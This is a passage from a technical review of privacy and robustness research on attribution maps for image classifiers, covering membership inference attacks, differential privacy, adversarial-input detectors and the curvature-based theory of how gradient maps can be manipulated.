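| Likelihood ratio on the loss | 5.4% | 9.5% | 0.570 |

With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attacker who wrongly names 10 non-members as members would correctly identify 12 members with the single threshold, about 250 with VAR-LRT and about 930 with L1-LRT. The single threshold is barely better than guessing at this false positive rate, in line with what Shokri and colleagues found on images. About 99% of the candidates named using L1-LRT would be members, but only because half of all candidates are members. If 1% of candidates were members, about half of those named would be non-members.

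L1-LRT also outperformed the same kind of test applied to the loss. Huang and colleagues call that comparison a brief proof of concept, and it covers only one dataset, one network and one attribution method. They also claim that their attacks, unlike attacks on the loss, don't need the true label. This seems wrong for the procedure as they describe it, because an example needs a label before it can be included in a shadow model's training data. Shokri and colleagues had considered a separate threshold for each example and rejected it for this reason. An attacker could instead use the target model's predicted label, but it will sometimes be wrong.

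The gap between VAR-LRT and L2-LRT is odd, since the variance is usually close to the squared L2 norm divided by $d$. The use of normal distributions may explain part of the gap. A single threshold works equally well on a quantity and on its square, because both rank the examples in the same order, but a normal curve that fits one will fit the other badly. Squaring stretches the largest values, and a bad fit in the tails matters most at very low false positive rates. Consistent with this, the two attacks are much closer at a false positive rate of 1% than at 0.1%. The fit is very unlikely to explain all of the difference on Food 101, a collection of photographs of dishes, where VAR-LRT had an AUC of 0.517 and L1-LRT had 0.780, again with gradient times input.

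The choice of attribution method matters as much as the choice of summary. On CIFAR-10, L1-LRT did as well on saliency maps as on gradient times input, but with integrated gradients it found only 2.6% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. For gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and noisy copies of the input, VAR-LRT found 0.12%, about the same as guessing. L1-LRT found 0.6%, so some signal remained. Random sampling probably hides the signal, since it changes the value of the summary from one run to the next even when the model stays the same. That would also be consistent with how the simpler attacks failed on SmoothGrad.

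None of these experiments altered a map to mislead the attacker, but the formulas show how it could be done. Suppose a company trained on records it had no right to use and expects an auditor to run VAR-LRT. For the plain image above, the two normal curves cross at a variance of about 2.8. Multiplying every score by 1.1 would raise the variance from 2.5 to about 3.0, so the test would favor non-membership, while the heat map would look the same. Someone falsely claiming that a company had used their photograph would want to lower the variance instead. Rescaling every map wouldn't help the company against an auditor who uses a single threshold, because the maps would still be ranked by variance in the same order and the auditor could move the threshold. An auditor running VAR-LRT could also estimate the scaling factor by comparing many images. To hide membership reliably, the company would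 therefore have to change members' maps differently from non-members' maps.

### Training with differential privacy

A company can also remove the signal honestly, by limiting how much the model learns from any one person. Differential privacy makes this precise. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

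$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. During training, the programmer limits the size of each example's contribution to every update and adds random noise. A map that someone computes from the finished model has the same guarantee, as long as the attribution method doesn't go back to the training data, for instance to pick its baselines.

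If $S$ is the set of models for which an attacker would answer "member", the definition limits the true positive rate to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate, plus $\delta$. If $\delta$ is ignored, the limit at a 0.1% false positive rate is 0.16% for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 0.27% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.74% for $\varepsilon = 2$. For $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula gives nearly 300%, which is no constraint because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

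Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models at these four levels and repeated their attacks. On most of the private models, L1-LRT did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10 it still did slightly better than guessing at $\varepsilon = 8$, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ for gradient times input and saliency maps. They conclude that private fine-tuning removes most of the risk and keeps accuracy high. At $\varepsilon = 8$, though, the privacy guarantee is too weak to matter, so the only evidence of protection is that the attacks they tried did poorly, and a better attack might do more. They also left open whether the maps of a private model are still useful as explanations.

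### Attacks on whole maps

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods with an attack that uses the entire map. The attacker trains a shadow model, computes maps for its members and non-members, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The results bear on whether the map contains a membership signal at all, but they don't measure how much a variance or norm would have revealed.

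The main result is that explanations leak up to 74.9% more than earlier work had reported. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 10.4% of training examples with SmoothGrad and 4.9% with integrated gradients. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it identified 43.5% with integrated gradients.

These numbers probably exaggerate the danger. Ben Hmida and colleagues first drew members and non-members from the same distribution, as is usual, and the attack found between 0.07% (for SmoothGrad) and 0.52% of members across the seven methods they tried. They got the higher figures after taking the non-members from a different distribution. A classifier trained on such data may partly learn to recognise unfamiliar pictures, which is easier than recognising whether the model trained on a picture. They also took the shadow model's members from the target's own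 training data and reported the best of 20 random seeds. When they used separate data for the shadow model, SmoothGrad's 10.4% fell to 5.7% and LIME's 10.3% to 4.6%, but the figure for VarGrad, which measures how much a gradient map varies under noise, rose from 6.8% to 9.0%.

The second half of *DeepLeak* is about how the people who publish attribution maps can alter them to leak less about the training data. For attribution methods without settings to tune, Ben Hmida and colleagues clip extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and then add Gaussian noise. For the others, they search for settings that leak less. They report that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, though some of the remaining leakage was large. For example, integrated gradients on GTSRB still revealed 15.9% of training-set members at a 0.1% false positive rate.

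Such changes must also affect the summaries. Clipping can only lower the norms, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the variance of a map by about $\sigma^2$ on average. But Ben Hmida and colleagues measured leakage, not the summaries, so their results don't show how well VAR-LRT would work on the altered maps. The loss of usefulness they report, at most 3.3% on average, is also weak evidence of what readers lose, because they judge usefulness by how little a map changes when the input changes slightly, and a blank map would get a perfect score on that test.

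Private training reduced accuracy much more in Ben Hmida and colleagues' comparison than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. It lowered accuracy by 10% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$, 8% on CIFAR-100 and 2.5% on GTSRB. This may be because Huang and colleagues fine-tuned large networks pretrained on images, whereas Ben Hmida and colleagues trained small ones for 100 passes over the data. *DeepLeak*'s changes to the maps don't alter the model, so they don't reduce its accuracy, but they come without any formal guarantee.

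In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) compare 25 studies of privacy attacks that use explanations and conclude that no family of explanation methods is uniformly unsafe. Nine of the studies concern membership inference, and of these only the one by Shokri and colleagues puts a threshold on the variance of a feature attribution. The nine don't include the likelihood-ratio attacks of Huang and colleagues. Oksuz and colleagues leave out work that manipulates explanations for reasons unrelated to privacy or to copying a model, so their conclusions apply to reading explanations, not falsifying them.

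Their most useful demand is about baselines. To find out what an explanation leaks, one should run the same attack with and without it, and keep the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries fixed:

$$\Delta = M(\text{attack with the explanation}) - M(\text{attack without it})$$

where $M$ is whatever measure of success the study uses. They give the example of a 2024 attack by Liu and colleagues, which alters the pixels that a map marks as important and watches how the model's confidence falls. Choosing the pixels without any map also beat the older attacks by a wide margin, so some of the success came from the repeated queries. By this standard, the table above doesn't show what gradient times input adds for an attacker who already has the loss, because no row combines the two. Shokri and colleagues did combine them and found no gain, but with the weaker kind of attack.

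Withholding the maps may not be enough either, because Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who compute explanations themselves from the model's predictions or a substitute model. They also warn that averages hide the people most at risk, since outliers and difficult examples repeatedly leak more than the rest.

### Catching adversarial inputs

In membership inference, a low variance suggests that an example is far from the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues instead use high variance to detect adversarial inputs. An attacker who wants to change a prediction with the smallest possible perturbation will stop just past the boundary, where blanking a single pixel can noticeably change the probability. The leave-one-out scores should then be unusually spread out.

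Yang and colleagues tested a residual network on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The standard deviation, MAD and IQR of the attributions all rose, and most of the adversarial images had a larger spread than a typical natural image. All three measures worked well as detectors, and Yang and colleagues chose the IQR, which did slightly better. They also tried integrated gradients, but leave-one-out gave the best results on every dataset.

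The same reasoning implies a weakness in the detector, because the spread of the scores depends on the network's confidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting $c$ for how far the new class's logit must exceed the original one's. With $c = 0$ the attack stops at the boundary, and with a large $c$ the network ends up confidently wrong. If removing a pixel lowers the difference between two logits by 0.5, then removing it at the boundary changes the probability from 0.5 to about 0.38. When the difference is 10, removing the same pixel changes the probability by about 0.00003, some 4,000 times less. Every score in the map shrinks in this way, so the spread shrinks too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the IQR, like several other detectors, fails when the confidence of the adversarial images varies.

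Their remedy, ML-LOO, looks inside the network. An adversarial image starts out almost identical to the original and ends up in a different class, so its internal representation must drift away from the original's layer by layer. Yang and colleagues expected the middle layers to keep signs of uncertainty even when the output looks certain. For a neuron with activation $f_n$, they compute

$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)})$$

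which is leave-one-out with the neuron's activation in place of the class probability. This takes no extra runs of the network, because each run for ordinary leave-one-out already produces the internal activations. They summarise the map of each neuron by its spread, and a logistic regression learns from examples how to weigh these numbers.

With 1,000 adversarial images and their originals for training and another 1,000 pairs for testing, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.995 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the residual network. It caught 86% of the adversarial images while wrongly flagging 1% of natural ones. When trained on adversarial images with a mixture of confidence levels, it had an AUC of 0.988 on high-confidence images, 0.840 on mixed ones and 0.711 on low-confidence ones. It caught 12% of the low-confidence images at the same 1% false-positive rate. The detector therefore did worst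 on the images near the decision boundary, which had motivated the method, apparently because weights that suit the mixture don't suit those images. The three rival detectors still did worse than ML-LOO on all three groups.

A detector trained only on Carlini–Wagner images generalised better to some attacks than to others. Its AUC was 0.994 against one attack that needs no gradients. Against the fast gradient sign method, which changes all the pixels in a single step, its AUC was 0.796 and it caught only 4% of the adversarial images at a false alarm rate of 1%.

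The spread rises in these experiments as a side effect of changing the label, and none of the attackers tried to keep it down. Yang and colleagues criticise another detector, a neural network that examines saliency maps, because an attacker who knows about it could fool it and the classifier at the same time. The same objection applies to their own detector, since an attacker can also take into account a logistic regression on the spread of the scores.

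Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) object in *PASA* that ML-LOO needs adversarial examples to learn from and a separate detector for each kind of attack. This takes a lot of computation and assumes that the defender knows which attacks to expect. PASA learns only from ordinary inputs. It adds random noise to an input, measures how much the logits and the integrated-gradients map change, and rejects the input if either change is outside the normal range. Its attribution statistic measures the difference between two maps rather than the spread of values within one.

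According to Bhusal and colleagues, noise affects adversarial images more than natural ones on simple data such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 they find the reverse. They argue that its natural photographs lie close to decision boundaries, while adversarial images lie in regions with no training data, where a little more noise changes less. Yang and colleagues describe almost the opposite for the same dataset. Both could be right about different attacks, since the Carlini–Wagner attack can stop at the boundary, while an attack that always makes the largest change allowed may go far beyond it. If so, a high spread marks inputs near a boundary, whether or not they are adversarial.

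Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with four earlier detectors that also learn only from ordinary inputs, one of which uses leave-one-out attributions. They report that PASA's AUC, averaged over several attacks, was 14% higher on CIFAR-10, 4% higher on CIFAR-100 and 35% higher on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also tested attackers who knew about PASA and tried to defeat it. They report that PASA remained competitive, and that attacking the prediction and the attribution together took more computation.

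## Why gradients can change while the prediction stays the same

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its outputs on the training examples are close to the correct answers, and testing checks its outputs on other examples. Neither step uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which describes how the output would change if the input moved slightly. (Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the weights.) Two networks can therefore give nearly identical outputs everywhere and still have very different input gradients.

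A function of two variables is enough to show this:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.001 \sin(5000\,x_2), \qquad \nabla f = \big(1,\ 5\cos(5000\,x_2)\big)$$

The second term is a ripple only 0.001 high, so the output is always within 0.001 of $x_1$. But the ripple's steepest slope is its height times its frequency, and $0.001 \times 5000 = 5$. Moving $x_2$ from about 0.000314, where the ripple is at a crest, to 0 has these effects:

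| | $x_2 \approx 0.000314$ | $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $x_1 + 0.001$ | $x_1$ |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| L1 norm | 1 | 6 |
| L2 norm | 1 | 5.1 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 4 |

An attacker who needs exactly the same output can also raise $x_1$ by 0.001, because the gradient doesn't depend on $x_1$. The combined change to the input has a length of about 0.00105. A stricter tolerance on the output wouldn't prevent the attack, since a ripple with a thousandth of the amplitude and a thousand times the frequency has the same slopes.

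Some attribution methods are less affected by this ripple. If a function is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, integrated gradients gives each feature the change in its own term, so with a baseline of zeros the score for $x_2$ never exceeds 0.001. With gradient times input, the score for $x_2$ stays small only near $x_2 = 0$, and around $x_2 = 1$ it swings between about −5 and 5. But deep networks aren't sums of separate terms, and attackers have changed their integrated-gradients maps too.

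The ripple is a made-up example, but trained networks behave somewhat like it. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added random noise to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. When the noise had a standard deviation between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range, the network's accuracy fell only mildly, but the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps before and after adding noise fell much further. The random noise changed the maps without any search for a harmful direction.

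### Level surfaces and curvature

The general account of this weakness, from Dombrowski and colleagues in 2019, is geometric. Let $g$ be the output that the map explains. The level surface through an input $p$ is the set of all inputs with the same output:

$$S = \{x : g(x) = g(p)\}$$

With two features, the inputs that give the same output form a contour line, like a line of equal height on a hiking map. An attacker who wants to keep the output fixed has to stay on that line.

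The gradient is perpendicular to the level surface because the output changes at the rate $u \cdot \nabla g$ when the input moves in direction $u$, and this rate is zero for any direction along the surface. Ghorbani and colleagues had already used this geometry to explain why attribution maps are fragile. They describe the decision boundaries of large networks as roughly piecewise linear with many transitions, so a small step near a transition can turn the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

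In a linear model, the level surfaces are parallel planes and the gradient is the same everywhere, so an input attack cannot change the gradient map. In a deep network, the surfaces bend, so the gradient can change as the input moves along them. For a CIFAR-10 image, keeping one output fixed leaves 3,071 of the 3,072 independent directions to move in, wherever that output's gradient isn't zero. Keeping all ten logits fixed still leaves at least 3,062.

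Curvature measures how sharply the surface bends. Let $n = \nabla g / \|\nabla g\|$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the L2 norm. If $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 along the surface and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $g$, then moving in direction $u$ turns $n$ towards $v$ at the rate

$$\frac{v \cdot H u}{\|\nabla g\|}$$

These rates form a symmetric matrix with $d - 1$ rows and columns. Its eigenvalues are, up to a choice of sign, the principal curvatures $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{d-1}$. Each one is the reciprocal of a radius, so a curvature of 10 means the surface bends like a circle of radius 0.1. At the crest in the sine example, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the second derivative in $x_2$ is −25,000, so the level line there has a curvature of 25,000 and bends like a circle of radius 0.00004.

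Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, derive the same formula and apply it to trained networks. A decision boundary is the level surface on which the difference between two logits is zero. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with smooth activation functions and examined boundary points near 50 correctly classified images. Every point had directions of both positive and negative curvature. The curvature was notably larger in directions that lead to nearby adversarial examples than in random directions.

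They also found that the training method affected the curvature of the decision boundaries much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did, which fits the argument that accuracy hardly constrains the gradient. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs, made the boundaries flatter. This is indirect evidence about attacks on attribution maps, because an attacker who preserves the prediction moves along the level surface through the image, not along the decision boundary.

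### The theorem on turning gradients

Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues turns the picture into a bound. It applies to a network whose activation function is softplus, a smooth substitute for ReLU with a sharpness setting $\beta$. Take a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the input $p$, and assume two things about the part of the level surface $S$ inside it:

1. It is connected, so that one can travel between any two of its points without leaving it.
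2. The gradient has a length of at least some $c > 0$ at all of its points.

Then for every point $p_0$ in that part of the surface,

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_S(p, p_0)$$

The left side is the distance between the two normalised gradients. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in that part of the surface. $d_S(p, p_0)$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and on $c$.

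The proof starts by differentiating the network twice, which shows that the size of the Hessian $H$ is at most $\beta \tilde{C}$, where $\tilde{C}$ is a sum of products of the sizes of the weight matrices. Dividing by the gradient's length, which is at least $c$, limits every principal curvature to $\beta \tilde{C}/c$, so $C = \tilde{C}/c$. Each short step along the surface can then turn $n$ by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the step's length, and adding up the steps gives the theorem. The second condition is necessary because the direction of a very short gradient is unstable. If the gradient is $(0.001, 0)$, subtracting 0.002 from the first score reverses its direction.

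The theorem uses the distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight-line distance when the surface is folded. Two almost identical images can therefore be far apart along the surface, and their attribution maps can differ drastically even where the curvature is moderate.

The bound can also be very loose. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the theorem gives no information once $|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_S$ reaches 2. In the sine example, the route along the level line is about 0.00107 long, and multiplying by 25,000 gives a bound of 27. The actual distance between the normalised gradients is 1.27, a turn of 79 degrees. Although low curvature guarantees a stable direction, an attacker may be unable to turn the gradient far even if the curvature is high at one point. For example, a ripple with a height of one billionth and a frequency of a million has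 second derivatives of up to 1,000, but its slope never exceeds 0.001.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

Most networks in the early attack papers use ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A ReLU network is therefore linear within each of many small regions, and its level surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. The curvature is zero on the pieces and infinite at the edges.

Two neurons can reproduce the sine example. Let

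$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

and start at $x_1 = 1$. Moving $x_2$ from −0.0001 to 0.0001 raises the output from 1 to 1.0005, and lowering $x_1$ by 0.0005 cancels even that. The gradient jumps from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$, so the norms and the variance change exactly as in the table above.

Softplus replaces the kink with a smooth bend:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

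The slope of softplus is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, which rises from 0.12 to 0.88 as $z$ goes from $-2/\beta$ to $2/\beta$. A large $\beta$ confines this rise to a narrow interval and makes softplus almost indistinguishable from ReLU. The two differ most at $z = 0$, by $(\ln 2)/\beta$. The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, which is the source of the factor $\beta$ in the theorem.

If softplus replaces ReLU in the two-neuron network, the effect of the same step in $x_2$ depends strongly on $\beta$. At $\beta = 100{,}000$ the second score rises from 0.0002 to 4.9998, which is nearly the full jump. At $\beta = 100$ it rises only from 2.49 to 2.51. This is why smoothing the activation function can serve as a defence.

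The theorem gives no finite bound for a ReLU network, because $\beta$ would have to be infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by treating ReLU's second derivative as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike that is zero everywhere except at the kink and has a total area of 1. The slope then jumps by a fixed amount at the kink, and the resulting bound depends only on the weights.

Kinks are an extreme case of curvature, and gradients can change without them, as they do in the sine function. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) treat the curvature of the output as the source of instability in gradient maps, even though they point out that vision transformers typically use GELU, a smooth activation function.

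A network with a single neuron, however smooth or sharp, isn't open to an attack that holds the output exactly fixed. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses the model $f(x) = a(w \cdot x)$, with weights $w$ and activation $a$, and finds that the largest second derivative of $a$ and the size of $w$ control how stable the gradient is. The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = a'(w \cdot x)\, w$$

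which always lies along the same line. If $a$ is strictly increasing, as softplus is, keeping the output fixed means keeping $w \cdot x$ fixed, and then the gradient can't change at all. The instability in that analysis comes entirely from perturbations that also change the output. To change the map at a fixed output, an attacker needs at least two neurons that respond to different combinations of features, as in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$.

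### The length of the gradient

Theorem 1 limits the direction of the gradient but not its length, because it concerns the normalised gradient $n$, which always has length 1. Dombrowski and colleagues call the normalisation merely conventional because it doesn't affect the importance of one pixel relative to another. That is true for a heat map, but the gradient's norm is its length, and its variance depends mostly on that length.

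The function $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 + 1000\,x_2)$ shows how independent the two can be. Its gradient is

$$\nabla g = (1 + 1000\,x_2,\ 1000\,x_1)$$

On the line $x_1 = 0$ the output is 0. The line has zero curvature, so the theorem guarantees that the gradient's direction won't change as long as its length stays above zero. But moving $x_2$ from 0 to 0.01 along this line changes the gradient from $(1, 0)$ to $(11, 0)$. Both norms rise elevenfold and the variance rises from 0.25 to 30.25, while the output and the normalised map stay the same.

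This example also contradicts Mehrpanah and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, which replaces the level surface with the graph of the function and the normalised gradient with the gradient itself. Their formula for curvature implies that the gradient can change by at most about 7 over this step, but it changes by 10. Their main argument still holds because it uses the Hessian, which does limit changes in the full gradient.

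The missing piece is the rate at which the length changes. The squared length is $\nabla g \cdot \nabla g$. When the input moves in direction $u$, the gradient changes at the rate $Hu$, so the squared length changes at the rate $2\,\nabla g \cdot Hu$. Dividing by twice the length gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\|\nabla g(x + tu)\|\,\Big|_{t=0} = \frac{u \cdot H \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|} = u \cdot H n$$

This holds wherever $g$ has second derivatives and the gradient isn't zero.

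The gradient's length can change along a flat level surface because curvature and change in length depend on different entries of the Hessian. Curvature depends on $v \cdot Hu$, where $u$ and $v$ both run along the surface, while the change in length depends on $u \cdot Hn$, where $n$ is perpendicular to it. Either entry can be large while the other is zero. In the last example, with $u = (0, 1)$ and $n = (1, 0)$, the entry for length is 1,000 and the entry for curvature is 0. The function $g(x) = \|x\|$ shows the opposite case. Its level surfaces are spheres, so the gradient turns as the input moves along them, but the gradient's length is 1 everywhere except at the origin, where the gradient is undefined.

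An attack can still change the L2 norm of the gradient when the norm's rate of change is zero at the starting point. In the sine example, the path starts at a crest, where $H\nabla f = 0$, so the rate is zero in every direction. Halfway along the path, the norm is already growing by about 17,000 per unit of $x_2$, and it ends at 5.1.

### What follows for the variance and the norms

The consequences for the summaries are derived mathematically. The attack experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues can't confirm or refute them, because both teams rescaled their maps, which removes the length. The noise experiment has a similar limitation, because multiplying all the scores in a map by a positive number doesn't change a Pearson correlation. These experiments show that the pattern of scores can change while the output stays nearly fixed, but they don't show how much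 the norms or the variance changed.

The L2 norm of a gradient map is the length itself, so it changes at the rate $u \cdot Hn$. The variance, with $\mu$ for the mean score and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, changes at the rate

$$\frac{2}{d}\,(\nabla g - \mu \mathbf{1}) \cdot H u$$

Keeping the output fixed only requires $u$ to be perpendicular to the gradient. Unless $H(\nabla g - \mu\mathbf{1})$ is zero or parallel to the gradient, some direction on the level surface changes the variance, and the opposite direction changes it the other way at the same rate. An attacker can therefore raise or lower the variance, and either change can help against membership inference.

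If the gradient changes direction but keeps the same length (L2 norm), its L1 norm can still change by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$ as the scores become more or less concentrated. The variance changes only if the mean score changes, so it hardly changes when positive and negative scores nearly cancel both before and after.

The Hessian also limits how far each summary can move. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that if the size of the Hessian is at most $H^*$ everywhere, the full gradient can change by at most $H^* L$ over a path of length $L$. Unlike Theorem 1, this covers the gradient's length, and the path doesn't have to follow a level surface. Three bounds follow from it:

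$$|\Delta \text{L2 norm}| \le H^* L, \qquad |\Delta \text{L1 norm}| \le \sqrt{d}\, H^* L, \qquad |\Delta \text{std. dev.}| \le \frac{H^* L}{\sqrt{d}}$$

They are worst cases. The factors of $\sqrt{d}$ reflect how each summary scales with the number of features, so they don't make the L1 norm easier to attack in relative terms.

Another version of the bound applies when an attacker may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. Let $K$ be the largest L1 norm of $Hu$ over all inputs the attacker can reach and all vectors $u$ whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. The L1 norm of the gradient then changes by at most $\epsilon K$. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, use this kind of Hessian norm to calculate how far an input must move before its label changes. They divide the classifier's margin by the sum of the gradient's norm at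 the input and a term for how much curvature can increase that norm along the way.

Relative changes are often more informative than absolute ones. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, define the normalised curvature of a function as the Hessian's largest stretching factor divided by the length of the gradient, plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Doubling a network's output doubles both the Hessian and the gradient, so the ratio stays the same. If it is at most $M$ along a path of length $r$, and the tiny constant is ignored, the rate formula gives

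$$e^{-Mr} \le \frac{\|\nabla g(x')\|}{\|\nabla g(x)\|} \le e^{Mr}$$

With $M = 5$ and a perturbation of length $r = 0.1$, the L2 norm can change by a factor of at most 1.65. The variance can change by a factor of at most about 2.7 if positive and negative scores nearly cancel both before and after the perturbation. Raising the norm by 10%, which was enough to reverse the verdict on the plain image in the invented membership example, requires $Mr$ to be at least 0.095.

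Srinivas and colleagues found that normalised curvature was about the same on training and test examples, but the size of the Hessian alone differed. This suggests that attackers can change the norm by roughly similar percentages for members and non-members. However, the bound depends on the highest curvature along the whole path, not just the curvature at the example.

All of this assumes that the output is either fixed or free to vary in a known way. If the attacker only has to preserve the label, they can shrink the gradient of a two-class model's probability by making the model more confident, because that gradient contains the factor $P(1 - P)$ from the previous section. This works even when the logits are linear. In that case the level surfaces are flat and the gradient's direction stays the same.

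## Changing the input to change the map and its summaries

An attacker usually finds a direction that changes the map but not the output by choosing a number that measures success, differentiating it with respect to the pixels, and changing the pixels in many small steps. This number can be based on a few of the map's scores, the whole map, or a summary such as the variance.

### Draining the top scores and moving the centre

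Ghorbani and colleagues attack a normalised map $I(x)$, in which each entry is a feature's share of the total absolute score. Their three attacks each try to increase a different quantity:

$$D_{\text{top}}(x) = -\sum_{i \in B} I_i(x), \qquad D_{\text{region}}(x) = \sum_{i \in A} I_i(x), \qquad D_{\text{centre}}(x) = \|C(x) - C(x_0)\|_2$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $B$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring features of its map, and $A$ is a region that the attacker picks. The top-$k$ attack drains the features that mattered most, and the region attack draws the scores into $A$. The third attack moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average position of the pixels, weighted by their shares:

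$$C(x) = \sum_{i,j} I_{ij}(x)\,(i, j)$$

All three attacks follow the same steps.

1. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels.
2. Move each pixel up or down by 0.5, depending on the sign of its entry in that gradient.
3. Pull back any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.
4. After 300 rounds, return the image with the largest $D$ among those that still have the original label.

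The attack doesn't use the prediction until its last step, yet Ghorbani and colleagues report that the network's confidence didn't change significantly. They also measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the class score fastest on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe the two as orthogonal. This suggests that an attacker can change the map or the class score without automatically changing the other, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

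The main experiment used SqueezeNet, a small image network, and 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. After random changes of $\pm 8$ per pixel, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000. The top-$k$ and centre attacks changed the maps far more, and the two were about equally effective as measured by top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation. Visually, the centre attack changed the maps most, while random noise hardly altered their overall shape. Ghorbani and colleagues give only examples of the region attack, such as a picture of a trailer truck for which the maps from all three methods moved to the cloud above it.

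The centre of mass is also a summary, since it reduces the map to two numbers, and this experiment attacked it directly. But it measures where the scores are located, while the variance measures how spread out their values are. Suppose four pixels in a row have the scores $(3, 1, 0, 0)$. Their shares of the total are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the centre lies at position 1.25. Reversing the map moves the centre to 3.75 but doesn't change the variance. Halving every score changes the variance but doesn't move the centre. A successful attack on the centre therefore doesn't show that an attacker can change the variance.

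The top-$k$ results also don't show whether an attack changed the map's variance. An attack that cuts the first pixel's share from 0.75 to 0.25 might produce $(0.25, 0.75, 0, 0)$, which has the same variance as before, or four equal shares, which have zero variance. The L1 norm of the shares is always 1 because Ghorbani and colleagues normalised the maps, so that an attack couldn't succeed just by making every score larger or smaller.

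Their own simplest example shows what this leaves out. In a model with one neuron, $g(w \cdot x)$, a small step $\delta$ multiplies every score by approximately the same factor:

$$1 + \frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

The attack changes the norms but not the shares, so a normalised map wouldn't show it. The output also changes, as it must with a single neuron. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, which tends to grow with the number of features. Ghorbani and colleagues use this to argue that large inputs are easier to attack. Consistent with this, they found CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than the much larger ImageNet ones, although the two experiments used different networks.

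### Reaching a chosen map

In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues set a more demanding goal, which was to give one image the map of another. Their attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) = \|h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

by gradient descent, starting from the original image and clipping the pixels to the valid range after each step. The first term is the squared distance between the current map and the target $h^t$. The second is the squared change in the network's output, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the attacker pay more for such changes. Nothing in the loss penalises a large perturbation. The perturbations stay small because the search begins at the original image and takes short steps.

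Gradient descent needs the derivative of this loss. If the map is the gradient of the predicted class's output, with Hessian $H$, the first term contributes

$$2H\,\big(h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - h^t\big)$$

The attack needs second derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero wherever they exist, so they don't show which neighbouring linear piece has a more useful gradient. Both teams therefore compute the steps on a copy of the network that uses softplus instead of ReLU. The resulting images still fool the original network.

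Dombrowski and colleagues also raise the sharpness $\beta$ of the softplus from 10 to 100 during an attack. A low $\beta$ probably lets distant kinks influence the search, while a high $\beta$ keeps the softplus copy close to the real network. They saw slightly better results with this schedule but say it isn't essential.

The main experiments used VGG-16, a standard image network, with ImageNet and 100 images for each of six attribution methods:

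- the plain gradient,
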